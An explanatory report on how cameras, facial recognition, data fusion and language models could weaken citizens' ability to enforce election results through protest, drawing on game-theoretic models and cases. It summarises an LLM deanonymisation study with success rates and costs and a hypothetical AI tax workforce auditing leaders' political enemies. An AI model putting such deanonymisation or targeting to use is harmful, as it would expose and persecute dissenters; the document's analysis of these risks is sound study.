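# Surveillance technology and the people's power to enforce election results

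## What does it mean for the people to enforce a vote?

Popular enforcement is the public's ability to make a government obey an election result through protest, strikes, refusal to cooperate or, in extreme cases, revolt. Political scientists consider it one reason that governments give up power after losing elections. It has become part of the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) because police forces and security agencies can now buy cameras that recognise vehicles and faces, and software that compiles the camera data into files on individuals. If these tools make mass protest too dangerous or too easy to stop, a government that loses an election may have less to fear from staying in power.

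An election by itself only identifies a winner. The people who commanded the police and the treasury before the vote still command them the next morning. Peaceful handovers are less common than citizens of old democracies may assume. In the lecture *Democracy*, political scientist Adam Przeworski (2024) counted 555 elections since the Second World War that transferred power, but also 320 coups. In *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, Przeworski (2014) reported that, as of 2008, 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never had one party yield power peacefully to another after an election.

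Several groups can make a losing incumbent leave office. A court can declare the result binding, though it relies on officials to carry out its ruling. The losing party may desert its leader because its other politicians want to compete in later elections and expect to win some. Civil servants can certify the count and stop taking the loser's orders. The armed forces can decline to keep the loser in office, or can install someone other than the winner. Foreign governments can withhold recognition, aid and trade, and the public can make the country ungovernable.

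The public's part is the hardest to see because it is usually a threat that nobody has to carry out. Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013) begin their study with four incumbents who left after elections: George H. W. Bush in the United States, Nicolas Sarkozy in France, Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and Eduard Shevardnadze in Georgia. Bush and Sarkozy conceded at once. Milošević and Shevardnadze first claimed victory and left only after crowds had filled the streets. According to the theory of popular enforcement, the public mattered in all four cases because Bush and Sarkozy could foresee protests if they refused to leave. But they may have had better reasons for leaving, and a quiet handover leaves little evidence of which reason mattered.

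James Fearon's formal model in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006) starts from the point that no authority above the state can force its rulers out. Democracy therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that those in power obey election results because disobeying would leave them worse off. Popular enforcement is one way to make them worse off, and most forms of it need no weapons. A march shows how many people object. A strike withholds labour that the government needs to run trains, ports and tax offices. Refusal to cooperate can be as small as a clerk not processing an order or a police commander calling in sick. The last resort is revolt, an attempt to remove the rulers by force.

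Some crowds try to overturn a vote rather than enforce it. On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump, who had lost the US presidential election two months earlier, broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming the result. Surveillance tools that help police identify people in such a crowd may protect an election, which is one reason the argument about these tools is not simply for having fewer of them.

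### The claim in four premises

Frank Church, a US senator then leading an inquiry into the intelligence agencies, raised this worry on television in August 1975. He warned that the agencies' technology would leave citizens under a dictatorship no way to fight back, because the government could learn of even the most careful effort to organise resistance. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI might erode human influence without any sudden takeover, argues that protest and unrest serve as an implicit check on the state, and that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it could exert any pressure. The paper considers a future in which AI has also replaced many taxpayers and soldiers. The claim examined here is narrower and concerns the kinds of tools that police have begun to use. It rests on four premises, each of which could be wrong.

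1. Governments obey election results partly because the public could resist if they did not. This is false if losers leave for other reasons alone, such as habit or the hope of winning next time. Habit has some support in Przeworski's analysis of about 3,000 elections since 1788: countries took nine elections on average to reach their first change of government at the polls, but only 3.4 to reach the second and 2.3 to reach the third. The premise also fails if the public lost its power long before anyone built a plate reader. A vote once doubled as a forecast of who would win a fight, Przeworski argued in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), and it stops being one when fighting becomes a matter for professionals with technical equipment. Strikes and refusals do not depend on winning a fight, however, so tanks alone do not settle the matter.

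2. Resistance needs large numbers, people to organise it and some safety from reprisal. Numbers are hard to reach because of a coordination problem: each person will protest only if they expect enough others to do the same. Police can arrest a hundred people in a square but not half a million, and nobody wants to be among the hundred. The premise is false if a small group in the right place, such as air traffic controllers, can do the work of a crowd, if crowds form without organisers, or if people come out whatever the danger.

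3. Technologies of surveillance and coercion reduce the numbers, the organisers or the safety. They could do so by deterrence, which means that people stay away from protest because they expect the state to identify and punish them. They could also do so by pre-emption, in which the state stops organisers before a protest grows. This is false if the systems are too inaccurate to find the right people, if protesters learn to evade them, or if citizens gain as much from technology as the police do. Brookings, in *How technology is altering citizen protests* (2025), found no obvious winner in the United States, where organisers had just used social media to bring thousands of people to a march on the White House at little notice. The same commentary judged that authorities often prevail where a country drifts towards authoritarian rule. One of its examples was Poland, whose government nevertheless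 lost its majority in the 2023 election and left office.

4. Other checks do not make up the loss. Judges, party colleagues, generals and foreign governments may still push a loser out, and if they can do it without a threatening public behind them, a weaker public changes little. The premise also fails if courts, councils or voters can restrain the systems before a government turns them on a crowd. Against that stands the ratchet effect, the tendency of surveillance systems, once built, to outlast the government and the purpose that created them.

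The argument depends on all four premises, but it does not require protest to become impossible. A government deciding whether to defy a vote weighs its chances of success. A modest drop in the chance that a general strike would succeed could lead an undecided government to defy the vote, but it would not affect a leader who never considered staying in office.

### Cameras, faces and joined records

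A licence-plate reader is a camera that records the plate, time and place of each passing vehicle. Software converts the plate image to text, so a search takes seconds. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, operates a network of these cameras across the United States. Thousands of law enforcement agencies in 49 states can search and share its data across jurisdictions, as Rankin and Lauer reported in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026).

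Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* lists little more in each record than the plate and its state, the date and time, the camera's location, and features of the vehicle such as colour and make. But a search for one plate across many cameras can show where a car has been, and a search of one camera's records for a single hour can show every car that drove towards a rally. The plate identifies the car's registered owner, who may not have been driving, and the system does not record people who come on foot or by train.

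Facial recognition software, which matches a face in an image to a named person, covers some of that gap. The program reduces the face to a string of numbers that describes its features, and compares that string with others made from named photographs, such as police mugshots or driving-licence pictures. It then lists likely matches, ranked by similarity. An operator who accepts weak matches will miss fewer people but misidentify more. Such errors can produce a false positive, a person the system wrongly flags as a threat. Masks make matching harder, and Brookings noted that some places have outlawed them at protests.

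Data fusion joins records from separate sources into one searchable file on a person, place or vehicle. For example, a plate reader might log a car near a square an hour before a rally, phone records might place the owner's handset in the square, and a list of union officers might include the owner's name. Each record could have many innocent explanations, but together they suggest that the owner is an organiser. The difficult step is matching names, numbers and addresses in different databases to the right person, and a mistake attaches one person's history to another.

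Palantir is a US company that sells governments and businesses platforms for combining and analysing data. It started in 2003 with software for counterterrorism investigations. In its annual report to investors, *Form 10-K*, Palantir reported 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion, 54% of it from government customers. It also stated that it does not collect or sell data but helps customers integrate data they can already access.

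Plate reading and face matching already depend on an older kind of AI, software that learns patterns from examples. Large language models, the AI behind chatbots, let more people use the results, and faster. An officer can type a question in ordinary language, where an earlier system might have required an analyst who could write database queries. A model can connect a nickname in a message with a legal name in a court file. It can also condense thousands of pages about someone into a paragraph, though that paragraph may contain mistakes that a hurried reader will miss. Palantir has let customers connect such models to their own data since 2023.

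States watched their citizens long before AI, but AI may change surveillance most by reducing the money and labour it requires. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six AI systems from the United States to China, including Flock's, argues that this reduction is dramatic for large-scale surveillance. Before AI, surveillance could be slow work. Between the 1950s and 1973, the CIA and the FBI opened and photographed more than 215,000 pieces of mail, and CIA officers sometimes carried envelopes away in briefcases to open at night. An agency that relies on such labour must choose in advance whom to watch, but one that can search everybody's records can wait to choose until after a protest has begun.

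### Knowing and acting

Surveillance is finding out what people do, where they go and whom they know. Coercion is using arrests, beatings, job dismissals or credible threats of these to make people obey, with or without such knowledge. Sania and colleagues also take coercion to include threats and intimidation as well as violence. They call intimidation and harassment that come before any open challenge "anticipatory repression", which includes much of what this report calls pre-emption.

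A state can have one of these two abilities without the other. If it has many soldiers but few records, it can clear a square, but its troops cannot tell an organiser from a passer-by and will punish people more or less at random. Even excellent records go unused if the police are unwilling to act on them. When a plate reader flags a car, somebody still has to read the alert, give an order and send a patrol. The people who do this work are the enforcers, meaning the police, soldiers, officials and contractors who carry out a government's orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats their ability to refuse as a check on government in its own right, which automation could weaken even if every citizen remained willing to protest.

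A camera can frighten people before anyone gives an order. The Brookings commentary opens with a scene in Washington in 2025, when troops were deployed to assist the city's police. A neighbour filmed masked men detaining someone in the street. One of the agents then took out a camera and filmed the neighbour, who stopped recording and went home. The commentary reports no threat and no arrest of the neighbour. This looks like a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or activity because they think they may be watched, although one incident cannot show how common the reaction is. The camera was frightening because the neighbour did not know what the agent would do with the recording. People who trusted the courts to protect a bystander would have had less reason to go home.

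So the same equipment can matter little under one government and a great deal under the next, depending largely on what the new government inherits. According to the City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*, police in the North Carolina city delete plate records after 30 days unless they are needed for an investigation. Officers must also document a law enforcement reason for every search. A new administration would inherit the cameras and about a month of most drivers' movements, and could then rewrite the 30-day rule.

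## Why would a government that loses an election leave office?

Liberal theorists since John Locke have assumed that virtue alone will not make rulers give up power. They usually argue that the public, or a large part of it, must be ready to protest or rebel if a government tries to stay. Fearon found a puzzle in this argument. If the threat of revolt is strong enough to make a ruler hold elections and obey the results, the public could use the same threat to demand good government directly, without elections. His solution is that people who cannot see how the government treats everyone else find it very hard to threaten revolt together, and that elections make this easier.

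### A threat that citizens have to make together

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights against the state as a coordination problem among citizens. As Fearon describes the model, a ruler faces two groups and can violate the rights of one, both or neither. Resistance is costly and succeeds only if both groups take part. A group whose own rights are safe would rather not resist. It joins only if it expects that deserting the other group now will leave it without allies when its own rights are violated. If both groups expect this, the ruler does best to respect the rights of both. The groups must agree on what counts as a violation, but they can disagree about everything else.

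Fearon extended the idea to a large population. Suppose a ruler collects 100 units of revenue each year, hands some to the citizens and keeps the rest. The citizens see who got what, and each then decides whether to protest. The ruler falls only if enough people protest, and each protester suffers some loss whether or not the ruler falls. Everyone values next year's income at 90% of this year's.

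One stable outcome is dictatorship. If nobody expects anyone else to protest, nobody does, and the ruler keeps all 100 units. Every citizen may hate this, but a lone protester ends up worse off and changes nothing.

A better outcome can also be stable. Suppose that all citizens will protest if the ruler short-changes any of them, and that the ruler knows it. A ruler who seizes everything gets 100 units once and then loses office, while one who hands out 90 units a year stays in office and keeps 10 every year. If people value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, that endless stream is also worth 100 units. Citizens can therefore extract up to 90 units a year by threatening to revolt. If they demanded more, the ruler would do better to take everything and leave. In general, the citizens' combined share cannot exceed δv, where v is the yearly revenue and δ is the weight that people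 give to next year relative to this year.

Citizens must also find it worthwhile to carry out their threat to protest. A citizen who protests loses c today and regains the usual share, x, from next year onwards. This is worthwhile if x is at least c(1 − δ)/δ, which is one ninth of c in this example, so people who got almost nothing from the old arrangement will not protest to restore it.

This version of the model has no election, and an election wouldn't help, because everybody already sees exactly what the ruler did. Fearon drops that assumption next.

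### What an election adds

Citizens usually know how they are doing but have only a vague idea of how the government treats everyone else. Fearon proved that if this is so, and if outsiders notice a protest only once it reaches a certain size, no peaceful arrangement gives the citizens anything. The ruler can give one person less than their due because nobody will notice a solitary protest, and can do the same to everyone else in turn. Fearon added that a government might suppress very small protests before most people heard of them.

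A fixed electoral calendar gives people with unrelated complaints the same moment to act. If a country always votes in the first week of May, everyone knows when that week has passed without a vote, and everyone knows that the others know it. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Lost pensions and demands for bribes rarely become common knowledge, even when they affect many people.

A vote count combines millions of private judgements into a public result. A ruler who loses and stays has visibly broken a rule, just like a ruler who cancels the vote. In Fearon's model, citizens who can credibly threaten revolt in both cases can get as much from the ruler as if they had watched every decision. The ruler has to hold the election and supply information that might end their career, because refusing would itself provoke a revolt.

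Elections also spare the public some pointless revolts. Suppose that an honest government still presides over bad times one year in ten, because of drought or a foreign recession. Without elections, citizens who cannot tell bad luck from theft can keep rulers honest only by rebelling whenever times are bad, so they revolt about once a decade even under honest rulers. With elections, they can vote the government out instead. The government leaves only because everyone expects a revolt if it ignores the vote, and as long as that expectation holds, nobody has to rebel.

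### One citizen and one march

Fearon's results concern whole populations, but each person has to decide whether to protest. Suppose a government has lost an election and refuses to leave office, and a citizen is considering joining a march against it. The numbers that follow are invented, and only their relative size matters.

Joining costs her c = 2, for lost wages and a day in the cold. If the march succeeds, she gains b = 10 from having taken part. If it fails, the authorities punish her with probability p, and the punishment, perhaps a lost job or some months in prison, costs her F = 100. Let q be her belief that the march will succeed. If staying at home is worth zero, joining is worth

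qb − c − (1 − q)pF

She joins if this is greater than zero, which means

q > (c + pF) / (b + pF)

With p = 0.01, the expected punishment pF is 1. The bar is then 3/11, so she joins if she thinks the march has more than about a 27% chance of success. A higher p raises the bar, which is one way surveillance could matter.

The gain b has to be a personal or moral reward that comes only to those who take part, such as pride, a sense of duty or the respect of friends who also went. It cannot be the benefit of living under the rightful government, because she would enjoy that whether or not she marched. Suppose the rightful government is worth 1,000 to her and her presence raises the chance of success by one in a million. Marching for that reason alone would gain her 0.001 and lose her at least 2. If everyone reasoned this way, nobody would march, which is the free-rider problem.

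Egorov and Sonin (2014), in *Incumbency Advantage in Non-Democracies*, included this kind of reward in their model of protest against dictators. They call it a "warm glow", and it is larger for people who are more dissatisfied with the regime. Protesters who fail still get part of it. In the example above, a citizen who valued even a failed attempt at 1 would need only a 20% chance of success, and one who valued it at more than 3 would march with no chance of winning.

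People differ in how much they value taking part, so a crowd can grow in stages. With the other numbers unchanged, someone with b = 20 joins at a 14% chance of success, while someone with b = 5 waits until the chance is 50%. The most committed people come out first. If enough of them do, others see them and raise their own estimate of success, and more cautious people join. If too few do, the others stay home, even if most of them want the government gone.

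Fearon offered other answers to free-riding. In his model, citizens protest because they fear that failing to do so even once will destroy the public's reputation for resisting. He doubted that this would motivate individuals in a very large population, since hardly anyone would notice if one person stayed at home. It is more plausible for a small number of organised groups, which can share information and decide together. He also pointed out that protesting in a large crowd is safer and can even be fun, citing Ukraine's 2004 Orange Revolution. In all of these explanations, organisers and visible early crowds matter a great deal.

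### Why a losing vote share brings people out

The election result can give the citizen in the example a basis for estimating the chance of success. *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013) models an election with no legal force. The result is only a public sign of the incumbent's popularity, made less reliable by chance and fraud. Each citizen knows her own opinion of the government and uses the result to learn about other people's. If the government does badly, a discontented citizen learns that others share her discontent.

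Protesters are safer in larger crowds. Little and colleagues cite a report that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria ordered snipers to shoot ten people at each protest. If snipers shoot ten people regardless of the crowd's size, each protester's average risk of being shot is one in ten in a crowd of 100 and one in a thousand in a crowd of 10,000.

The incumbent sees the same election result as the public, estimates how many people will protest, and leaves if the number is too high. The incumbent therefore leaves if their vote share falls below some threshold. That threshold might be 35% or 58%, and it would change from one election to the next with the weather or the mood of the police. Little and colleagues call such a handover semi-democratic because the legal definition of winning does not affect whether the incumbent leaves.

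The legal rule matters when the same election result could lead to either a large protest or a small one, depending on what people expect of each other. The law gives them a shared cue. If everyone expects a large protest whenever an incumbent with less than 50% of the vote refuses to leave, that expectation leads people to protest, and an incumbent who foresees this leaves office. Many other thresholds would work equally well, but half the votes is the one everyone already has in mind, which makes it what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point.

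This works best when elections are informative and citizens are not too polarised. In a bitterly divided country, people decide whether to protest based more on how much they hate the incumbent and less on what they expect others to do. In the model, if protesting becomes sufficiently harder or riskier, the 50% rule can fall outside the range that the public is able to enforce, and an incumbent who loses under that rule can stay in office.

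Little and colleagues derived these results mathematically rather than from data, so the model cannot be used to measure how close a real country is to that point. It helps explain why the number of potential protesters need not be large. Even high estimates put turnout at the Russian protests after the 2011–12 elections at 250,000 to 300,000 people, less than 1% of the population. The citizens in the model represent people who might protest, and a change in the behaviour of that minority could decide whether a government feels safe.

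### When the violation is unclear

Fearon thought that people's power to enforce election results was most likely to fail through subtle fraud. Few governments need to cancel an election outright. They can charge one opposition figure with a crime, pressure a newspaper, fill the electoral commission with supporters and inflate the vote count in a few districts. Each step is too small for everyone to see it as the signal to resist. Fearon's example, in 2006, was Vladimir Putin's Russia.

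Election observers can give citizens clearer evidence of whether an election was fair. Marinov and Hyde (2014), in *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, note that opposition parties in new democracies often allege fraud whether or not it happened, so a leader who expects the accusation either way gains little from running a clean election. A critical report from reputable foreign observers helps citizens coordinate against a leader who cheated, while a favourable report discredits a loser who falsely alleges fraud. Marinov and Hyde found that protests after elections were more likely, and lasted longer, when international observers had issued negative reports.

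This is evidence that public information about an election affects protest. It is weaker evidence that the reports themselves caused protests, because observers tend to write their harshest reports about the worst elections, where obvious cheating could have caused protests without any report. A separate finding by Hyde comes closer to an experiment, because the choice of polling stations that observers visited in Armenia's 2003 presidential election was close to random. Fearon reports that in the first round the incumbent received almost 6% less on average at the stations they monitored, presumably because their presence prevented some fraud.

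Lawful acts can also blur the signal. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue that democracy depends on institutional forbearance, meaning that officials don't use all their formal powers. *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability* (Ingham 2025) connects this idea with popular enforcement. It defines forbearance as avoiding acts that are within the rules but that many people would think break them, or would expect others to think break them. In 2016, for example, Republican senators refused to hold hearings on Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court. Ingham argues that the refusal was a failure of forbearance even if it broke no rule, because so many people disagreed about whether it did.

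The harm comes from what citizens then conclude about each other. Many would defend democracy if they expected enough others to join in. When they see their neighbours accept what looks to them like an abuse, or denounce what looks like a lawful decision, they suspect that those neighbours care only about their party. They then expect fewer people to join the next protest and become less willing to join it themselves, even against a clear violation. In the example of the march, q has fallen before the government has broken any rule. Ingham notes that an aspiring autocrat could exploit this by choosing acts of doubtful legitimacy.

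Ingham's argument also accounts for people who rise up against an honest result. Donald Trump's supporters could not watch the counting in 2020 and had to rely on people they trusted, some of whom told them that the election had been stolen. Ingham writes that their resistance to Joe Biden's inauguration was what the theory would predict of citizens who believed this. People enforce the result they believe in, so popular enforcement protects elections only where most people can find out who won.

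Ingham supports the theory with examples but does not test it. He also does not advise officials to hold back in every case, because restraint that preserves citizens' trust in each other can weaken democracy in other ways.

### Parties and armies

A defeated government may also leave because it hopes to return. Przeworski defined democracy in 1991 as a system "in which parties lose elections", and his explanation of why they accept losing is mainly about organised parties. According to Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses*, he considered a democracy consolidated when all the losers want is to try again under the same conditions. In *Why do Political Parties Obey the Election Results?*, Przeworski thought that self-interest was enough, without any love of democracy, and judged cultural explanations highly unlikely.

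To illustrate Fearon's version of the argument with numbers, suppose that a party of the rich and a party of the poor can either hold elections or fight for permanent control. Fighting would destroy 20% of the value of governing, and the rich would win the fight 70% of the time. Fighting is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the rich and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the poor. Both parties prefer elections if the rich can expect to win between 56% and 76% of them. If the rich expect to win only 40%, they will fight. Democracy survives when each party's chance of winning elections is reasonably close to its chance of winning a war.

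Fearon objected that a weighted coin would serve this purpose better than an election, because the parties could set its odds to match the military odds. Przeworski accepted the comparison and used a coin toss to explain why even minimal democracy might keep the peace. In his account, incumbents leave office both because they expect another turn and because they want to avoid provoking violent resistance.

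A ruling faction that controls the army may prefer to fight after losing an election, according to the version of the paper that Fearon published in 2011. The winners may be unable to buy the faction off, because it has little reason to believe they will keep paying once it gives up power. A party system can solve this problem if today's losers have a fair chance of winning later. But voters then have less control over politicians, presumably because a party that expects to return to power has less to fear from a bad record.

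Algeria had no such solution in 1991. Little and colleagues recount that an Islamist party, the Islamic Salvation Front, won more than twice as many votes as its nearest rival in the first round of the parliamentary election, and the military cancelled the second round.

Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2015), in *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, go further and leave mass resistance out of their explanation altogether. Their theory concerns countries that hold meaningful elections but lack a free press, civil liberties or the rule of law, such as Kenya, Nigeria, Honduras and Indonesia. They argue that people who cannot make their leaders provide these things are surely too weak to enforce an election. They also point to moves towards democracy that elites led with little popular agitation, such as Cabo Verde's in 1991 and Taiwan's in 1996.

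In their model, several powerful groups compete to lead the state, and a leader has nothing to fear except a coup by the others. But a leader who loses an election and refuses to go can offer to forget the matter and hold the next election as usual. The rivals will prefer this to a coup, which could fail and bring violent reprisals. If the leader knows that they will accept, the threat of a coup will not make the leader leave office.

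Voters have no power to rebel, but they make the threat of a fight credible. They turn against a leader who ignores their vote, which worsens that leader's prospects at the next election. The rivals cannot simply return to their old bargain, because it depended on the leader's earlier prospects. They therefore have more reason to fight, and a leader who foresees this steps down.

This is a serious objection to Fearon's hopeful claim that the threat of revolt gives citizens good government as well as elections. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the public can defend the election itself. People who fail to coordinate against a corrupt judge or a decaying hospital may still coordinate against a cancelled vote, because they all learn of it on the same day. Bidner and colleagues concede that they too have a difficulty, since they must explain why voters have any role when elites hold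 all the power. Their answer requires voters to notice that a leader has defied them and to remember it at the next election.

### If elites do the enforcing

If Bidner and colleagues are right about a country, and its public could never remove the government, then using cameras and linked records to monitor crowds would make little difference to whether losers leave office. Monitoring politicians and officers still could. Rivals who plan to remove a leader also have a coordination problem, since none of them wants to move first and alone. Ingham observes that his own argument carries over to elites for this reason. A government has far fewer generals and party leaders to watch than citizens, and might watch them more closely. Doing so could weaken the elite's power to enforce election results, which the public benefits from but does not hold.

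In many countries the two checks probably work together. Bidner and colleagues mention a model by Casper and Tyson (2014) in which insiders learn from protests that a leader is weak and then move against that leader. The crowd only has to be large enough to change the minds of people who already hold power, including the commanders who must decide whether to order their men to clear the streets. Egypt in 2011 fits this pattern. Hosni Mubarak faced mass protests, his key supporters abandoned him, and he ended up under house arrest. If fear of identification had kept most of the protesters at home, those supporters would have had less evidence that he was weak. Popular enforcement can therefore matter even where elites make the final decision, but surveillance would weaken it only to the extent that elites base their decision on protests.

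In Przeworski's account, a party gives up power in the hope of winning it back. To have that hope, it must believe that the new government will hold a fair election and leave if it loses. One reason to believe this is that the party can bring its supporters into the streets if the new government doesn't. But surveillance systems pass to whoever takes office. A defeated government that expects its successor to use them against its organisers has less reason to trust the next election, and so less reason to accept the result of this one.

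## How could surveillance weaken the threat of mass protest?

Surveillance could deter ordinary citizens from marching, or help police prevent a march by stopping its organisers. It could also let a government punish opponents without imprisoning large numbers of them, and help it gauge how much discontent it faces. All of this depends on how well the systems identify people, and on how much the government minds when they identify the wrong people.

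### Deterrence

In the earlier example, a citizen weighed a gain of 10 from a successful march against a certain loss of 2 from taking part and a 1% risk of losing 100 if the march failed. She joined if she put the chance of success above about 27%. Suppose that the police now film the march, match faces to driving-licence photographs and, if the march fails, punish half of the people who came. Her expected punishment after a failed march rises from 1 to 50. Although she dislikes the government as much as before, she now joins only if she puts the chance of success above (2 + 50)/(10 + 50), or about 87%.

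Cameras also take away some of the protection that a large crowd gives its members. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), a classic sociology paper on how riots and strikes spread, assumes that joining a riot becomes less risky as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one person. But police with recordings can keep identifying people for months afterwards and send the penalties by post. The number of people they can punish then depends on how many cases they can process, rather than on how many vans and cells they have.

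In this example, protesters are punished only if the march fails, because a government that has fallen cannot punish anyone. Someone who is certain of success will therefore join however good the cameras are. Even if the police punished everyone who joined a failed march, people would need to be only about 93% sure of success to take part. An openly stolen election can thus overcome deterrence if it convinces people that nearly everyone else will come out too.

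Stronger surveillance may keep people from protesting when the theft of an election is less obvious. Fraud in a few districts might leave a citizen 60% sure that a march would succeed, which would be enough for her to join under weaker surveillance but not under stronger surveillance. Her confidence would probably fall too, because she knows that other people face the same cameras. Surveillance therefore lets a government get away with fraud less subtle than the kind that worried Fearon.

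The timing of punishment also matters. If police can recognise and detain her on the way to the square, she suffers even if the march succeeds. A 50% chance of losing 100 then outweighs a gain of 10, so she stays at home however confident she is that the march will succeed. This requires cameras that identify people in real time, which some local authorities already have. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) found that two English councils, North Tyneside and Preston, each operate more than 100 cameras with facial recognition. Their stated purpose is to tackle crime and anti-social behaviour, not protest.

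A government can also keep a public signal from reaching people. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user of the Chinese messaging app WeChat who sent a colleague a joke about Xi Jinping and immortality. The message appeared on the sender's computer but vanished from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it. If software blocked news of a stolen election in the same way, people might think their friends were silent because they didn't care.

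Citizens usually find out that others share their discontent through acts much smaller than a march. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models dissent on a scale from 0, for silence, to 1, for the most extreme act. The authorities notice extreme acts more easily than mild ones, and surveillance gives them a chance of noticing even the mildest. In one version of the model, they punish more extreme acts more severely. Suppose the most extreme act would bring a citizen a benefit of 1, but the punishment would do her harm of 1.25 if the authorities noticed it. Without surveillance, she does best to dissent at a level of 0.4, which gives her some satisfaction at little risk. She cuts back to 0.3 if the authorities have a 50% chance of noticing even the mildest act, and stays silent if that chance is 80%.

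Daymude and colleagues also simulated a government that rules 100,000 people and adjusts its policy by trial and error. In the run they describe, the government did not start with harsh punishments, because punishing most of the population would have been too great a burden. It first tolerated more dissent, then gradually tightened the rules. People dissented a little less each time to stay within the rules, and punishment became severe only when few people were left to punish. But when the population was bold enough to keep dissenting despite the early punishments, the government almost never reached this point and ended up tolerating nearly all dissent.

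That protection depends on punishment taking a lot of resources, so automated penalties that take few would weaken it. On the other hand, each simulated citizen decides alone, with no crowd to hide in or follow, so the model leaves out how one person's defiance can encourage others to defy too.

### Pre-emption

In Granovetter's paper, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join a protest before she will. Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts to march. The person with threshold 1 sees one marcher and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are marching.

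If police detain the person with threshold 1 the night before, the first person still marches, but everyone else is waiting to see at least two people march, so the one arrest keeps 98 willing people at home. (Granovetter replaced the missing person with another whose threshold was 2, which also leaves one marcher.) A newspaper would probably describe the marcher as a troublemaker and the public as content.

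The result depends on whom the police remove. Nobody marches if they remove the person whose threshold is 0, but 60 people still march if they remove the person whose threshold is 60. The police cannot observe thresholds, but they can look for people who attended earlier protests, hold office in a union or urge others to come. Data fusion combines these clues in one file. A short detention may be enough, since an organiser held over the weekend cannot lead a march on Saturday.

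Deterrence can break the same chain without any arrests. If new cameras make each of the 100 people want one more companion than before, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody starts the protest.

Real crowds are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the fixed thresholds with probabilities, so that people sometimes join slightly below their threshold or hold back slightly above it. At the lower of the two main noise levels, someone waiting for two others in a group of 100 has a 45% chance of joining when she sees only one. In this model, gaps like the one in the square rarely stop a march. A march can even begin without anyone whose threshold is 0 ("spontaneous instigation"), and these effects grow stronger in larger groups.

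Pre-emption is also harder in a larger population because more people share each threshold. In a city of a million people with the same even spread of thresholds, measured as percentages of the population, about 10,000 people would share each one, and the police would have to detain them all to open a gap. Pre-emption is much more practical against a movement that is still small, or one that relies on a few people to choose the time and place.

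Arresting organisers can also give others a reason to march. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) models a regime that can concede to an activist or repress the activist, either openly or secretly. The public may protest when it sees repression, but also when it sees neither repression nor a concession, because a successful secret arrest would look the same. Police who learn of a plan early have a better chance of keeping an arrest secret, because they can act before the activist has many followers who would notice. Surveillance could therefore reduce the backlash as well as the planned protest.

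### Fines, jobs and tax audits

A punishment much milder than prison can still deter people if it is likely enough. Suppose the government in the first example replaces the prison term with a fine that costs the citizen 10 instead of 100, but imposes it on half of the marchers. The bar becomes (2 + 5)/(10 + 5), or about 47%, well above the 27% that came from a small risk of prison. A fine is also less likely than a prison sentence to turn someone into a martyr.

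Hungary threatened to identify and fine protesters in 2025. In March its parliament restricted the right to assemble for LGBT rights and, according to Human Rights Watch's *Budapest Pride 2025* (2025), legalised facial recognition to identify organisers and participants. OPB's *Around 100,000 march in Budapest Pride event in defiance of Hungary's ban* (2025) reported that the authorities installed extra cameras in central Budapest before the banned Pride march in June, and that anyone caught attending risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints ($586). The organisers counted more than 200,000 people, compared with a previous record of 35,000, according to the German broadcaster DW. The police later said they would not prosecute people for marching.

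Even the lower estimate of 100,000 would be a record, and Human Rights Watch credits the government's attacks with drawing more people out. People who objected to the ban could protest against it by joining the march. But the maximum fine was modest, and the mayor of Budapest gave marchers some protection by hosting the march as a city event. A threat of dismissal or prison might have deterred more people, and nobody knows how many stayed at home because of the cameras.

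A government can also penalize selected people long after a march by suspending their benefits, passing them over for public jobs or opening tax inquiries, each with an official reason unrelated to protest. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a 2026 blog post by a member of OpenAI's staff writing in a personal capacity, describes a hypothetical AI workforce at the US tax agency that investigates its leaders' political enemies on a large scale. Even if each audit were correct, choosing whom to audit on political grounds would be an abuse, and a program handling one file at a time might be unable to detect it.

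Surveillance can also supply evidence for ordinary prosecutions. Privacy International's *Protest surveillance into court* found that prosecutors in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas use protest surveillance as evidence against activists. Defendants often struggle to challenge this evidence because the police gather it in secret, and material that would help the defence can go missing. Cameras add much less to the danger of striking, however, because employers already know who has not come to work.

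Surveillance may also weaken the threat of protest without anyone being frightened or arrested, by helping a leader predict when a protest would succeed. Suppose that defying a lost election would set off an overwhelming protest one time in three, and that being overthrown is far worse for a leader than retiring. A leader who cannot tell when this will happen would do best to leave office after every loss. A leader who can forecast it from messages, movements and past protests will leave only when staying would set off such a protest, and will stay in office after the other two-thirds of losses.

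### What AI makes cheaper

Windows on Theory notes that 1% of East Germany's population served as informants, in addition to the full-time staff of the Stasi, the secret police. AI can take over some of the reading, sorting and matching that such people did.

One example is identifying anonymous writers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could name the people behind anonymous accounts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. They then gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. In nearly all the other cases it gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a police force could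 try 10,000 accounts for at most $40,000.

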